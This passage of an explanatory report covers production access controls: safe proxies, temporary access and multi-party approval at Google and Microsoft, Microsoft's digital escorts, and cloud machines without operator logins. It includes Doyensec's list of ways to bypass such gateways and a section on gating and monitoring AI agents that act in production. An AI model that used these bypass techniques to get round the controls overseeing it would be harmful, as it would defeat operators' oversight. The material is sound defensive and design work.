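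This is closer to a narrow API than to the Tool Proxy, because the engineer requests an operation by name instead of sending a command line for the server to run. In Dodd's sample configuration, the traffic operation has a list of permitted groups but no approver. By October 2025, Reddit had three control towers and a handful of operations, and engineers were already using the traffic commands heavily in incidents and tests. Dodd presented no figures on errors or outages, so it isn't yet clear whether the system has made Reddit more reliable.

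### The costs of a central gate

A proxy is one more system to maintain and operate. Google lists this first among the drawbacks and offers no remedy, although each improvement to a central proxy benefits everything behind it.

A safe proxy can also become a single point of failure. Google runs several copies and requires the systems the proxy depends on to meet a reliability target. The teams that run those systems must also provide an emergency contact. But extra copies don't help if they all depend on a system that has failed. Google usually runs its Tool Proxies as Borg jobs, so a serious Borg failure could disable the tool engineers would use to repair Borg. Break-glass access exists partly for such cases.

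Some engineers would understandably rather connect directly, since the proxy adds a step and sometimes a wait to commands they already know how to run. Google also keeps break-glass access to win them over, and works with them to make sure they can reach their systems in an emergency.

An error in the policy can give the wrong people access or lock out the right ones. To prevent common errors, Google uses templates and automatically generated settings that are secure by default. However, an error in a template affects every service that uses it.

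The proxy is also an attractive target, because so many powerful commands pass through it. Google's proxy forwards the engineer's identity with each request and runs nothing under its own role, so an attacker who takes it over doesn't automatically gain high privileges. This protection works only if the system that receives the request can verify the identity. If it accepts whatever name the proxy sends, the attacker can pretend to be any engineer.

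### What security testers look for

*Testing Zero Touch Production Platforms and Safe Proxies*, a 2023 post by the security-testing firm Doyensec, lists 15 problem areas that the firm's testers examine. The firm recommends that anyone who breaks into a company's network look at these platforms first, as a way to gain more access. The list shows where platforms can fail, but Doyensec, which sells this kind of testing, doesn't report how often it found each flaw.

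Several of the flaws involve a policy that allows more than its authors intended. A command that looks safe may have dangerous options. The Unix tool `find`, for example, searches for files, but one option makes it delete every file it finds and another makes it run a different program on them. Doyensec therefore wants a strict list of permitted parameters as well as permitted commands. Its testers also examine how the proxy reads a command. If a proxy checks only the first word and then passes the whole line to a shell, an attacker can add a second command after a semicolon.

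The policy may also be sound but easy to bypass. If engineers can change who belongs to the approved groups through the same platform, an intruder with an engineer's account can too. A platform may apply stricter rules to typed commands than to RPCs, so an attacker can use RPCs instead. A single team's rules should only tighten the company-wide ones, or any team can switch off a protection that everyone else relies on.

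Approval usually involves a web page and chat notifications, and both are open to well-known attacks. A malicious site might make an approver's browser submit an approval without the approver's knowledge. An attacker might also forge a notification to make a request look routine, or block one that would have alerted a colleague.

Safety checks can fail if they receive false information. Doyensec describes a rule that permits reboots only while enough of a company's machines are running. An attacker who fakes the machines' replies to health checks can make stopped machines appear to be running, so the rule permits reboots it should block. Checks can also fail without an attacker if two requests arrive together, because each may pass before the other has taken effect. To prevent this, Doyensec proposes a single queue for all commands.

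The log can be a weakness, because command output may contain passwords or users' data. Doyensec attributes part of the problem to the operations teams that usually lead work on these platforms, who care more about preventing outages than about keeping data confidential.

### The deletion of UniSuper's private cloud

A tool can also do serious harm when nobody attacks it and its operators follow the rules. In early May 2024, UniSuper, an Australian pension fund with more than 647,000 members, lost its private cloud. This was a group of virtual machines that Google hosted for UniSuper alone, and it ran many of the fund's systems.

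Google Cloud's *Sharing details on a recent incident impacting one of our customers* (2024) traces the deletion of UniSuper's private cloud to its setup in early 2023. The private cloud had to be placed where Google had capacity, so Google's operators set it up with an internal tool instead of the normal process. They followed the company's internal controls but left one field blank. The system filled in a default that nobody knew about, a fixed term of one year, and automatically deleted the private cloud when the term ended. Google normally notifies customers before a deletion they have requested, but UniSuper had not requested this one and got no warning.

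Members could not log in until May 9, a week after UniSuper first reported the disruption, and the last member services returned on May 15. Pension payments and investment trading continued throughout. In a joint statement with Google, UniSuper (2024) said it had duplicated its systems in two geographies and that the deletion affected both. Google Cloud later described the setup as a single private cloud across two zones of one region. Either way, the duplicate did not protect UniSuper because the system deleted both copies. UniSuper recovered from backups, some of which it kept with another provider.

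Google Cloud doesn't describe the tool as a safe proxy or say whether a second person approved the request. But most of a proxy's protections would have made no difference. The operators had permission, so they would have passed a group check. A rate limit would not have stopped a single deployment. An approver might have noticed the blank field but could not have known what it would do a year later.

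A simple check could have prevented the loss. The tool could have rejected the blank field, or the system could have contacted the customer before deleting a private cloud that was still in use. Google already applied similar caution to missing entries in Annealing.

Google had replaced the tool with an automated process in late 2023, months before the deletion, but this did not remove the expiry date already in the system. After the incident, Google manually reviewed every other private cloud of this kind and corrected the behavior that had scheduled the deletion.

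### Seeing the effect before the change

A dry run, in which a tool reports what it would do without doing it, might have exposed the hidden default if the report had included the expiry date. In its 2026 paper on AI in operations, Google requires dry runs for any system that AI agents use to change production. An agent must send a request to Actus, a gateway that works much like a safe proxy, rather than run its own script in production. Actus offers a list of approved tools, performs a dry run, confirms that the request relates to an open incident and looks for conflicting actions. If the risk seems unusually high, it sends the request to an engineer for approval. Google wants the underlying safety checks to apply equally to people and agents.

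In *How Google SREs Use Gemini CLI to Solve Real-World Outages*, Carlesso and Medrano Llamas (2026) describe a simulated incident in which an AI assistant proposes restarting a failing program. The assistant selects a ready-made restart tool, software checks the request against policy, and an engineer approves it. The log records both the proposal and the approval. The restart fails because the fault lies in a recent configuration change.

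## Temporary access and approval by a second person

Safe proxies work best when an engineer already knows which command to run. An engineer still looking for the cause of a fault may need broader access, which Google and Microsoft both grant for a limited time, usually after a second person approves.

### Google's access on demand

With access on demand, Google replaces permanent membership of a production role with eligible membership. An eligible member has none of the role's privileges but may ask for them. The engineer requests only the access the task requires, gives a business reason and waits for another authorized person to approve. The engineer then joins the role for a limited time, typically less than a day. Google compares this to `sudo`, a Unix command that runs other commands with another account's privileges, but `sudo` does not require a business reason or a colleague's consent.

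The conditions are stricter for sensitive services. For some, the reason must refer to an ongoing production emergency. For the most security-critical services, people need approval even in an emergency, except when Google has locked itself out.

Google monitors the grants, and what people do while they hold them, for signs of a compromised account. It describes grants for its most sensitive roles as "exceedingly rare" but publishes no count. Google manually audits each of these grants to confirm that the engineer had a valid reason and to look for ways to make the next grant unnecessary. For example, if the engineer needed the role because no tool could make a certain change, Google can add that change to its tools.

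A made-up example shows how much temporary access can reduce exposure. Suppose 14 engineers belong to a role permanently. A week has 168 hours, so the team's accounts hold the role's powers for

14 × 168 = 2,352 account-hours a week.

If the engineers instead take two eight-hour grants a week between them, the total falls to 16 account-hours, less than 1% of the original figure. The risk probably falls by a smaller proportion, because engineers take grants when something is already wrong, which is when they are most likely to make a mistake. Someone who steals an eligible account can also still request access, and the protection then depends on the approver.

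A company can also grant temporary access on a schedule, for example to whoever is on call. Engineers then don't have to wait for access during an incident, but they also have it when there is no incident. Barrett and colleagues recommend temporary access mainly where a company has no finer control over individual actions.

They also want software to be able to check the reason for access. An engineer can type "debugging" into a text box on any occasion. A reference to a bug, an incident or a customer's case is more useful because a program can look it up. For instance, when a support worker opens a customer's payment details, the program can confirm that they belong to the customer who filed the case. Google says these structured justifications make audits possible at its scale. They take effort to build, and on-call and support staff may have to change how they record their work.

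### Microsoft's Lockbox

Microsoft bases its rule of zero standing access on the assumption that anyone, including its own staff, could threaten its services. Under an older approach, a company keeps the passwords of its privileged accounts in a vault, and administrators borrow them. In the Microsoft white paper *Enforcing Zero Standing Access*, Kumar and Shin (2018) object that these accounts are always privileged, so a thief who obtains one can use it at once. Administrators also share the accounts, which makes it hard to establish who did what. Microsoft instead wants each engineer to use a personal account that gains privileges only for the task at hand.

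According to Microsoft, engineers on Microsoft 365 need a background check, training and a manager's approval to get a service team account, which staff use to run the service. Microsoft repeats the background check every two years and the training every year, and it disables the account if either lapses. Before requesting privileges, an engineer with a basic account must also join a role that matches the job, again with a manager's approval.

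The engineer can then submit a request to Lockbox, the system that controls access to Microsoft 365. Microsoft lists six conditions for approval:

- The engineer is eligible for a service team account.
- The engineer belongs to the Lockbox role for this kind of work.
- The requested time is within the permitted maximum.
- The engineer has a legitimate business reason.
- The requested resource falls within the engineer's scope of work.
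- A manager approves.

Software can check most of these against its records, but a person has to judge whether the reason is good. Microsoft also requires the approver to be someone other than the requester.

Lockbox limits what the engineer can do as well as for how long. Engineers who use a remote desktop log in with a smart card from special laptops. Microsoft has disabled the USB ports on these laptops and removed email. Engineers who use a remote command line see only the commands that match their grant. For example, an engineer might be able to run `Get-Mailbox`, which displays a mailbox's settings, but not `Set-Mailbox`, which changes them. Lockbox resembles a safe proxy in this respect.

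Temporary access does not always involve a second person. On Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, the just-in-time system checks factors such as the scope of the request and how the engineer signed in. According to Microsoft, the request goes to an internal approver only if the rule for that kind of access requires one. Microsoft also offers customers a tool that applies zero standing access to their own administrators and can approve requests automatically. Kumar and Shin suggest that customers start with automatic approval and later add manual approval for certain tasks. Automatic approval still sets a time limit and leaves a record, but nobody considers whether the request makes sense.

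### When the customer decides last

Customer Lockbox adds an approver from outside Microsoft. Suppose a company reports a broken mailbox and a Microsoft engineer can't fix it without seeing the contents. A Microsoft support manager approves the engineer's request, and the company's designated approver then receives an email. If the company's approver refuses or does not respond within 12 hours, the engineer gets no access. If the approver agrees, the engineer gets access for at most four hours, and Microsoft records the engineer's actions in a log that the company can search.

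| Scheme | Last person to approve | How long access lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Google access on demand | Another authorized Google employee | Typically less than a day |
| Microsoft 365 Lockbox | A Microsoft manager | The time requested, up to a maximum |
| Customer Lockbox for Microsoft 365 | The customer | Up to four hours |
| Customer Lockbox for Azure | The customer | The time stated in the request |

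The customer's approver knows things that Microsoft's manager may not, such as how sensitive the data is. But the approver has little basis for judging whether the engineer needs to see it, and a refusal may leave the fault unfixed.

Customers must turn the feature on. For Microsoft 365, they also need one of the more expensive subscriptions or an add-on. The Azure version is free with a Microsoft support plan, covers a published list of services and leaves requests open for four days.

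Microsoft lists three situations in which its staff may see a customer's Azure data without a Customer Lockbox request. The first is an emergency outside normal procedures, such as a major outage or a security incident. Microsoft says these emergencies are rare and most don't require access to customer data. The second is accidental exposure, for example when an engineer records network traffic to diagnose a fault and captures some of the customer's data. The third is a legal demand from outside the company. Customer Lockbox for Microsoft 365 doesn't protect against legal demands either.

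In *Azure Lockbox Helps Customers Control Data Access by Microsoft*, the outside analyst Miller (2026) therefore advises customers to secure their encryption keys first, so that their data stays protected even if Microsoft staff reach the machines that hold it. Miller still recommends turning on Customer Lockbox, mainly for the record it creates.

### What a second approver can stop

Multi-party authorization (MPA) makes it harder for one person to do harm alone, whether by mistake or on purpose. It also makes outside attacks harder, because an intruder who controls one engineer's computer must still deceive a colleague or take over the colleague's computer.

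An intruder who has taken over one employee's computer may not find the approver's much harder to take over. Barrett and colleagues point out that in a large organization, everyone involved in an approval tends to use the same kind of centrally managed workstation. A single flaw may therefore let the intruder into many of them.

Companies have traditionally dealt with this by giving engineers a second computer, used only for production. In Google's experience, people soon want the same features on both, and the company ends up maintaining two expensive sets of equipment for a small group. Once managers stop worrying about the threat, they neglect the second set.

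Barrett and colleagues instead propose three-factor authorization (3FA), in which engineers confirm risky requests on their own phones. When an engineer sends such a request from a workstation, a separate service displays it on the phone. The production system acts only after the engineer confirms the request and the service sends a cryptographically signed message. Unlike a multi-factor login, which checks a person's identity at the start of a session, 3FA confirms one particular action. The phone must be well protected, but people accept restrictions on a phone, such as a short list of permitted apps, more readily than on their main computer.

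3FA does nothing to stop a malicious employee, because the same engineer makes and confirms the request. Barrett and colleagues therefore suggest combining it with MPA.

| Threat | Approval by a colleague (MPA) | Confirmation on the engineer's phone (3FA) |
|---|---|---|
| One malicious employee | Protects, if the colleague notices | Does not protect |
| An intruder on one workstation | Protects, if the colleague notices | Protects |
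| An intruder on many workstations | May fail, because the intruder can approve too | Protects |
| Two employees working together | Does not protect | Does not protect |

### Why approvers approve too much

Several of these protections depend on a colleague being willing to refuse a request. Barrett and colleagues describe an engineer who gets a suspicious request from a manager, a senior engineer or someone standing at their desk. Approving it takes a moment and avoids the awkwardness of refusing. They suggest letting approvers report a request to a security team afterward, which helps investigators but doesn't prevent the harm. They warn that a company will get little value from the system if it can't make refusal acceptable.

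Approvers probably accept requests without checking them more often out of habit than under pressure. Miller warns Azure customers about alert fatigue, the same inattention that Palatin and Beyer saw in Google's overloaded approvers. To reduce it, Miller advises sending each request only to the person responsible for the affected resource.

Independent audits of a sample of approvals can reveal careless habits. If auditors examine a random 10% and recognize every bad approval they see, their chance of finding at least one of ten bad approvals is

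1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 0.65, or about 65%.

Audits would miss a single malicious request nine times out of ten, and even when they found it, the damage might already be done. They can also become a formality. A good auditor needs to understand the work and be free to criticize it, and Barrett and colleagues note that these qualities are in tension. A teammate understands the work but may be a friend of the person who did it, and an outside auditor may want the company's business next year.

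Even an attentive, independent approver may be unable to judge a request. This is a particular risk with temporary access, because the approver lets someone hold a role for some hours without knowing which commands that person will run. Google's monitoring of the grants and Microsoft's limits on commands partly make up for this. A request to run one specific command gives the approver much more information, provided the approver understands the command.

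### Microsoft's digital escorts

In July 2025, the newsroom ProPublica reported that Microsoft had used engineers in China to help maintain the US Defense Department's cloud systems for nearly a decade. Some of the data on these systems directly supported military operations, although none of it was classified. The department requires people who handle such data to be US citizens, US nationals or permanent residents. Much of Microsoft's workforce is abroad, so the company put an American with a security clearance, known as a digital escort, between the foreign engineer and the system.

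An engineer in China would file a ticket, and an escort in the United States would pick it up. They met on Microsoft Teams, where the engineer briefly described the job, such as updating a firewall, and sent the commands. The escort pasted them into the federal cloud with limited inspection, so the engineer determined what the system ran despite having no direct access to it.

Many escorts had little chance of spotting a harmful command. Insight Global, one of the contractors that supplied them, advertised the job at a starting wage of $18 an hour. The main requirement was a security clearance, and technical skills were preferred but not required. Its team of about 50 escorts handled hundreds of sessions a month with engineers in China. "We’re trusting that what they’re doing isn’t malicious, but we really can’t tell," one of the escorts told ProPublica. Matthew Erickson, a former Microsoft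 engineer who worked on the system, said an escort would have no idea if a script named `fix_servers.sh` did something malicious.

Microsoft used escorts largely because of cost. Indy Crowley, the Microsoft program manager who dealt with the government on this, told ProPublica that defense officials had suggested hiring US citizens to maintain the cloud directly. He considered that too expensive and called escorts "the path of least resistance". Under federal guidance on maintenance at government sites, escorts were already supposed to be technically qualified as well as cleared. Several people involved, including one of Microsoft's cybersecurity leaders, said they had warned the company about the risk.

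Microsoft defended the arrangement, saying that its global staff had no direct access to customer data or systems, that escorts received specific training, and that a Microsoft employee in the United States reviewed requests through Lockbox. It also cited automated code reviews and other monitoring. Pradeep Nair, a former Microsoft vice president who helped develop the idea, thought these controls left minimal risk. Erickson said that an engineer could disrupt only a limited range of systems, and saw no extra threat from colleagues in other countries. Insight Global said it checked the technical abilities of everyone it hired. ProPublica reported no attack by an escorted engineer, but noted that it would be difficult to know whether one had occurred.

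Outsiders can't easily assess these defenses because Microsoft declined to explain how the Lockbox review worked. The escort's lack of skill mattered much less if a skilled engineer read every command before the escort ran it. But if the reviewer approved only the general purpose of a session, the escort may have run commands that no qualified person had checked.

Microsoft and the government also disagreed about disclosure. Microsoft maintained that it had described the escorts in its security documents. ProPublica obtained the 125-page plan that the company submitted in February 2025, which had several paragraphs on "escorted access". In them, Microsoft explained that screened operators would accompany unscreened personnel. It didn't mention that the unscreened personnel included foreigners in other countries, or that the escorts could be contractors from a staffing firm. The Pentagon's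 IT agency accepted the plan. Microsoft paid its outside assessor, Kratos, as the federal process allows. A former Microsoft employee alleged that the company was paying for the outcome it wanted, which Kratos strongly denied.

Soon after the first report, on July 18, Microsoft said it would stop using engineers in China for technical support to the US military, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a two-week review of the Pentagon's cloud contracts, according to The Japan Times (2025). Hegseth wrote that foreign engineers from any country should never have access to the department's systems. The department later softened its position, telling ProPublica that escorted foreign engineers might be an acceptable risk if they could only view systems, depending partly on their country. Microsoft had also used engineers in China to support the Justice, Treasury and Commerce departments, and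 suggested it would end that as well.

In late August, Hegseth announced a formal letter of concern to Microsoft over a "breach of trust". He also ordered a new outside audit and opened an investigation into whether the engineers in China had compromised national security, ProPublica reported. Microsoft said it would keep working with the government to meet its expectations.

In September the Pentagon changed its rules for cloud providers to bar personnel from adversarial countries and require escorts to be technically qualified in the system they were giving access to, according to ProPublica. Providers also had to log the identities of both escort and engineer, the engineer's country, the commands and any changes to settings. Requiring qualified escorts addressed the central problem, but the requirement may be hard to meet. The escort who spoke to ProPublica said the work varied too widely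 for anyone to train for all of it. Someone who could properly check every command could also do much of the work, and Microsoft had wanted to avoid the expense of hiring such people.

Congress made the ban law in December 2025. The law covers China, Russia, Iran and North Korea and prohibits both direct and indirect access, ProPublica reported. The ban applies even under a US citizen's supervision, according to GovWin IQ's *Cloud Computing Provisions in the FY 2026 NDAA* (2025). Summaries of the law differ on whom it covers. GovWin IQ describes a ban on citizens of those countries, while Nextgov's *Defense authorization bill includes billions for cyber, intelligence matters* (2025) describes a ban on people physically located there. A Chinese citizen working in Seattle would be covered only under the first description, and an American working in Shanghai only under the second. The law also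 required a briefing to Congress by June 1, 2026, and annual briefings for three years after that. The Pentagon did not respond when ProPublica asked at the end of 2025 about the status of its investigation and audit.

A further revision of the Pentagon's rules, dated June 30, 2026, appears to end escorting as a way to give people electronic access. In *DoW CSP SRG V1R7* (2026), InfusionPoints, a firm that helps cloud companies comply, interprets the rules as allowing escorts only for people who enter a building without using its systems, such as cleaners and delivery workers. Anyone who runs commands or provides technical support must meet the personnel requirements themselves, including a government background investigation. InfusionPoints expects providers to need time, because they can't control how fast the government completes investigations. It advises them to document any gaps and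 agree on interim access with the responsible official.

### AI agents as operators

Zero Touch Prod puts fewer obstacles in the way of automation than of people, so it matters which of the two an AI agent resembles. In one respect, an agent that repairs a service by itself is more like an engineer at a command line, because it chooses its actions during the incident, in response to logs and alerts that its developers never saw. Engineers can review an ordinary program before it runs and know roughly what it will do, but reviewing an agent's code in advance is not the same as reviewing the actions it will choose. The agent still seems to fit Google's description of the automated route as one with no people involved.

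Microsoft's account rules for Microsoft 365 don't fit an agent that investigates many kinds of faults well. People get service team accounts, which have no standing privileged access. Software gets service accounts, which have the minimum access needed for a particular purpose. An agent would need much wider permissions than a program that always does the same job, and if its service account held them permanently, Microsoft would be bringing back the standing access it had taken from its staff. A service team account doesn't fit well either, because it depends on background checks and annual training.

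Classifying each action makes more sense than classifying the agent. When an agent selects a tool that engineers have reviewed, and software checks the inputs, the action is much like any other change that passes a software check. When the agent writes a new command or asks for a powerful role, it should go through the same steps as an engineer: a reason tied to an incident, a narrow and temporary grant, and approval by someone else. Google's 2026 rules for AI in operations come close to this, as they include approved tools and a ban on standing access.

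Some of the safeguards need adjusting for agents. Limiting access to a few hours restrains a person fairly well, but software can issue many commands in that time, so a cap on the number or rate of actions would protect more. The log should identify both the agent and the person who assigned the task, much as the Pentagon's 2025 rules required the names of both escort and engineer. For a risky action under 3FA, the confirmation should come from the phone of the person who assigned the task, because letting the agent confirm its own request would add no protection.

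MPA works partly because two people are unlikely to make the same mistake at the same moment. A company might let a second agent approve requests, especially when they arrive faster than people can read them, but two agents built on the same model may well misread an incident in the same way, just as identical workstations can share a flaw.

A human approver avoids that problem but, like a digital escort, can have no good way to judge a command from a more knowledgeable source. Small, well-defined operations help here too, because an on-call engineer can assess a request to restart one program in one cluster much more easily than a long script that an agent just wrote.

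## Machines built so that no operator can log in

The safety of temporary access depends on the judgment of the person who approves it. A cloud provider can avoid this weakness by building machines with no way to log in, so there is no access to approve. AWS did this in 2017 with the Nitro System, which its rented servers run on. AWS, Apple and Google have since built such machines to run AI models.

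### Inside the Nitro System

Cloud providers usually divide a physical server into several virtual machines and rent them to different customers. A program called a hypervisor divides the server and keeps the customers apart. The AWS engineer Liguori writes in *AWS Nitro System gets independent affirmation of its confidential compute capabilities* that typical hypervisors give administrators full access to the system. A stolen administrator account could expose the data of every customer on the server.

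Nitro takes most of the work away from the hypervisor. AWS's *The components of the Nitro System* describes three main parts:

- **Nitro Cards** are small computers inside the server's case, with their own processors and firmware (the software built into a device). Customers' programs run on the server's main board, while the cards handle storage, networking and management. The keys that encrypt customers' data exist in readable form only in the cards' memory, out of reach of both AWS staff and customers' programs. One card, the Nitro Controller, is the only gateway between the server and AWS's management systems.
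- **The Nitro Security Chip** stops programs on the main board from altering the server's firmware. This matters most when a customer rents a whole server and runs it without a hypervisor. When the server starts, the chip also holds back the main processors until the Controller has checked the firmware.
- **The Nitro Hypervisor** assigns memory and processors to virtual machines, and starts and stops them on the Controller's command. It has no network software, no general-purpose file system and no shell. An intruder who found a bug in it would have no command line to use and no direct connection to AWS's network.

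AWS's *Passive communications design* explains that the hypervisor waits for commands from the Controller, and the Controller waits for commands from AWS's management systems. Both reply but never start an exchange. Logs and performance figures leave the server only when the management systems request them. An outgoing connection is therefore never part of normal operation, and any attempt to make one raises an alarm.

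AWS staff maintain the server through administrative APIs, and to use one, an operator needs a short-lived token that covers only certain commands on certain servers. The server checks the token before it acts, and AWS logs every request, including failed ones. Quotas limit how many servers a person can affect by misusing valid access. AWS can also replace the hypervisor or the cards' firmware while customers' virtual machines keep running, as long as the new version carries a valid signature.

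AWS's Nitro System limits operators to narrow APIs, much as Google does, but gives them no shell or break-glass login to the server to fall back on. Staff can still change the server through those APIs, so a malicious operator might be able to interrupt customers' work, but AWS designed Nitro so that the effect would be comparable to a minor hardware failure.

The promise doesn't cover storage volumes that a customer chose to leave unencrypted. Some staff can also still physically reach the machines, because AWS admits employees with a business need to its data centers. AWS's *Nitro System security in context* describes repeated identity checks and a log of every employee's entry.

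### What NCC Group examined

In late 2022, AWS hired the security consultancy NCC Group to review Nitro's design. Redford and Kuan (2023), in *Bewertung der Sicherheitsaussagen bezüglich der AWS Nitro System APIs*, the German edition of NCC Group's report, assessed seven claims:

1. AWS employees have no way to log in to the server.
2. The administrative APIs can't access customer content on the server.
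3. Employees can't access content in the server's own storage or in encrypted storage volumes.
4. Employees can't access encrypted data as it crosses the network.
5. Every use of an administrative API requires authentication and authorization.
6. AWS logs every use.
7. Servers run only tested and signed software, which employees can't install directly.

Redford and Kuan found that the design fully supported all seven. They interviewed senior Nitro engineers, read internal design documents and watched demonstrations over shared screens. But they ran no tests of their own and did not review how AWS had implemented particular components. They also excluded the hypervisor, the cards and their firmware, the physical security of the data centers, and a general assessment of the systems that manage AWS's rented servers.

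This kind of review can reveal a design that contradicts the company's promises, such as one with a forgotten maintenance command that copies a customer's memory. Redford and Kuan looked for other ways in and found none. But if a developer had left a debugging shell in the hypervisor by mistake, Redford and Kuan would probably have missed it. They cautioned that they could not guarantee that what AWS told them was accurate or that the machines matched the design. Their findings apply only to Nitro as it was in early 2023.

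AWS has since produced stronger evidence about part of the hypervisor. Saidi's *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* describes a small component that controls all access to customers' memory, which the rest of the hypervisor can't reach directly. AWS used formal verification, a mathematical proof that code meets its specification for every possible input, to show that the component isolates virtual machines from one another. So far the proof covers the operations that start, run and shut down a virtual machine. It assumes that the hardware and the compiler that turns the source code into a program both work correctly.

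The verified component runs on servers with AWS's Graviton5 processors, so customers on older servers don't benefit from it. AWS plans to let third parties inspect the code and the proofs, but until those inspections happen, customers have to rely on AWS's own claims about both.

### Attestation

Removing the login shifts trust from the people who operate the machines to the people who write and release their software. Anyone who could release a new signed version could, in principle, put a login back. Redford and Kuan found that AWS's release procedures gave a malicious operator or Nitro developer no opportunity to do this. But a customer who knows only that the current version has no login can't rule out that a later version will have one.

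Attestation addresses part of this problem by giving cryptographic proof of what software a machine booted. It typically works as follows:

1. As the machine starts, it computes a hash of each piece of software before running it, and a security chip records the hashes. These are called measurements.
2. The chip signs the measurements with a key that the machine's operators can't extract.
3. Another computer checks the signature and compares the measurements with a list of approved software.
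4. If they match, that computer sends its data or releases a decryption key.

Attestation shows which program is running but not whether it is safe. A version with a hidden login would pass if someone had put it on the approved list. The protection therefore depends on who controls the list and whether outsiders can inspect the software on it. Mantle, Private Cloud Compute and Private AI Compute all use attestation, but they differ on both points.

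### Mantle

Mantle is the inference engine behind Amazon Bedrock, AWS's service for using AI models from several companies. It runs the models and returns their answers. AWS described Mantle's security in December 2025 in *Exploring the zero operator access design of Mantle*. AWS staff can't sign in to Mantle's machines or read customers' prompts or the models' answers. Mantle has no SSH, Session Manager or serial consoles (basic text connections that often work even when a machine's network doesn't). AWS must also sign and verify every update to the inference software before deploying it.

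The machines that hold model weights and process prompts use attestation based on a security chip that Nitro provides to each virtual machine. AWS doesn't describe a way for Bedrock customers to check the attestation themselves, and it cites no outside review of Mantle.

According to AWS's *Endpoints supported by Amazon Bedrock*, all of Bedrock's models run on Mantle, and one of Bedrock's interfaces stores responses by default so that customers can continue a conversation. Under zero operator access, AWS promises that its operators can't read customers' data, whether or not the service keeps it after use.

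AWS offers the same attestation to customers who want to keep their own staff out of a machine. Its *Isolate data from your own operators* advises customers to remove all interactive access, make the storage read-only and allow only logged API calls.

### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple goes further in letting outsiders check its software. In 2024 it introduced Private Cloud Compute to handle AI requests too demanding for a phone or laptop. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* explains that the company ruled out break-glass access because, as with any open session, limits on what people do with it are very hard to enforce. For example, an engineer who backs up a failing server during an outage could accidentally copy users' data.

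Apple left remote shells and debugging tools out of these machines, and its staff can't load them onto a running machine. Each machine deletes the user's data after returning the response. It also generates new random encryption keys for its data storage at every restart, so anything left there becomes unreadable.

The user's device checks the attestation. Apple records the measurements of all the software in a public log that nobody can alter without detection, and the device encrypts each request so that only machines whose measurements match the log can read it. Apple also publishes the programs themselves, normally within 90 days, and gives researchers tools to run them on a Mac. If Apple added a login, it would have to publish the altered program, or users' devices would stop sending data to it. Somebody would still have to notice the change, perhaps up to three months after Apple began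 using it.

The security firm Trail of Bits, in *PCC* (2024), called the design far better than many existing ones. The firm had previously demonstrated attacks that replace a model's weights as a machine loads them, which checking only the program would miss. Apple says it protects the model files in the same way as the code. Apple also publishes regular outside audits of how it prepares and certifies the machines for service. The latest covers a period that ended on April 30, 2026.

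In June 2026, Apple extended the service to Google's data centers, the first time it had run on machines other than Apple's own (InfoQ, *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute to Google Cloud for the First Time*, 2026). These machines use NVIDIA's AI chips, Intel processors and Google's Titan security chip instead of Apple's hardware. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says that Apple still controls the software and that users' devices accept only versions it has approved. For components that could leak user data, attestation relies on hardware from at least two independent vendors, so compromising one vendor isn't enough to pass off a false machine as genuine. Apple also keeps a tamper-evident record of every Google machine in the service.

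With the extension, outsiders also need to inspect Google's host software, which runs beneath Apple's. Google Cloud says the companies developed an open-source version of the host software for this purpose. Apple introduced the protections gradually during a summer preview.

### Google's Private AI Compute

Google announced a similar service, Private AI Compute, in November 2025. It runs Gemini models for requests that contain sensitive material, such as messages or the contents of a user's screen. Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) says that nobody can open a shell on the machines and that staff can't reach user data even through break-glass access. This is stricter than Google's general practice, under which a few infrastructure teams still use a shell.

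Google also hired NCC Group, which examined this service in more depth than it had examined Nitro. *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, 2025) describes 100 person-days of work, 15 of them on the public report. The reviewers read the source code of some components and checked the settings of others. They did not review the AMD technology that isolates several of the service's programs.

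They reported 11 findings, none above medium risk. Two of the three medium-risk findings could let an attacker exhaust a program's memory. The third could let someone inside Google identify a user by matching the time a device obtained permission to use the service with the time a request arrived. Google replied that this would be difficult in practice because so many people use the service at once.

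The larger limitation is that attestation relies on a key that Google holds, rather than on the user's device checking measurements against a public log. Google's internal systems let a server use that key only after they have checked the server. Anderson and colleagues concluded that a single malicious insider could not get around this, but Google could if it decided as an organization to approve an altered server that copied user data elsewhere. They considered this power unavoidable because Google designs the chips and a chip must have access to the data it processes.

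Google publishes hashes of the service's programs, but as of November 2025, only Google and auditors with access to its internal systems could verify the components. Google planned to let outside experts inspect the attestation evidence in later releases.

| System | What it runs | Who can check the software | Outside evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nitro | Customers' servers | AWS, through its control hardware | NCC Group's review of the design |
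| Mantle | AI models on Bedrock | AWS describes no check by customers | AWS cites none |
| Private Cloud Compute | Apple's AI features | Users' devices and outside researchers | Published software and audits of provisioning |
| Private AI Compute | Gemini models for sensitive requests | Google and the auditors it admits | NCC Group's review of the design and some components |

Mantle and Private AI Compute protect users mainly from individual employees and from intruders who take over employees' accounts. Apple's public log also makes it harder for the company itself to change the software secretly. Users of all these systems must still trust the hardware makers.

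### Finding a fault from outside

Engineers on these systems must decide in advance what they will need to know when something breaks. NVIDIA's *Operations and Failure Handling*, guidance for confidential AI services, says operators need data on health, capacity, failures and attestation but not prompts, weights or keys. It summarizes the goal as "enough signal to debug availability, not enough to reconstruct confidential payloads".

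Apple leaves out general-purpose logging and allows only logs and metrics that it has defined and audited in advance to leave a machine. Google keeps ordinary error messages but removes the variable parts when a program is handling user data. For example, an engineer would see "could not read file" but not the file's name. Google acknowledges that bugs in this redaction are possible and says it has automated tests to catch them.

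When a program crashes, engineers often study a core dump, a copy of the program's memory at that moment, which may contain a user's prompt. Google turned off core dumps for the programs that handle user data. While NCC Group's consultants watched over a shared screen, Google's staff crashed the three main programs, and no dump appeared. The consultants noticed that Google's crash tool still displayed the programs' error output, and they asked Google to show that this output could never contain user data. Google answered that its redaction already covered the error output.

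If a fault is confined to one machine, engineers can move the work elsewhere and repair or replace the machine without having to diagnose the fault. When Nitro detects altered software at startup, it automatically removes the server from service. Google allows broader access to Private AI Compute's machines for repairs, but only before the service loads. Putting a machine in this state requires a fresh installation, and Google says staff can't use it to reach data while the service is running. NCC Group considered the access rules reasonable but did not check how Google had implemented them.

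Replacing machines doesn't help with a bug that they all share. If the bug is new, engineers can return to an earlier version. Otherwise they may have to reproduce it elsewhere. AWS says its staff occasionally can't diagnose a subtle Nitro fault on a production server. They then work with the customer, at the customer's request, to recreate the fault on hardware reserved for debugging. AWS accepts this inconvenience and says it therefore has to test more thoroughly before release.

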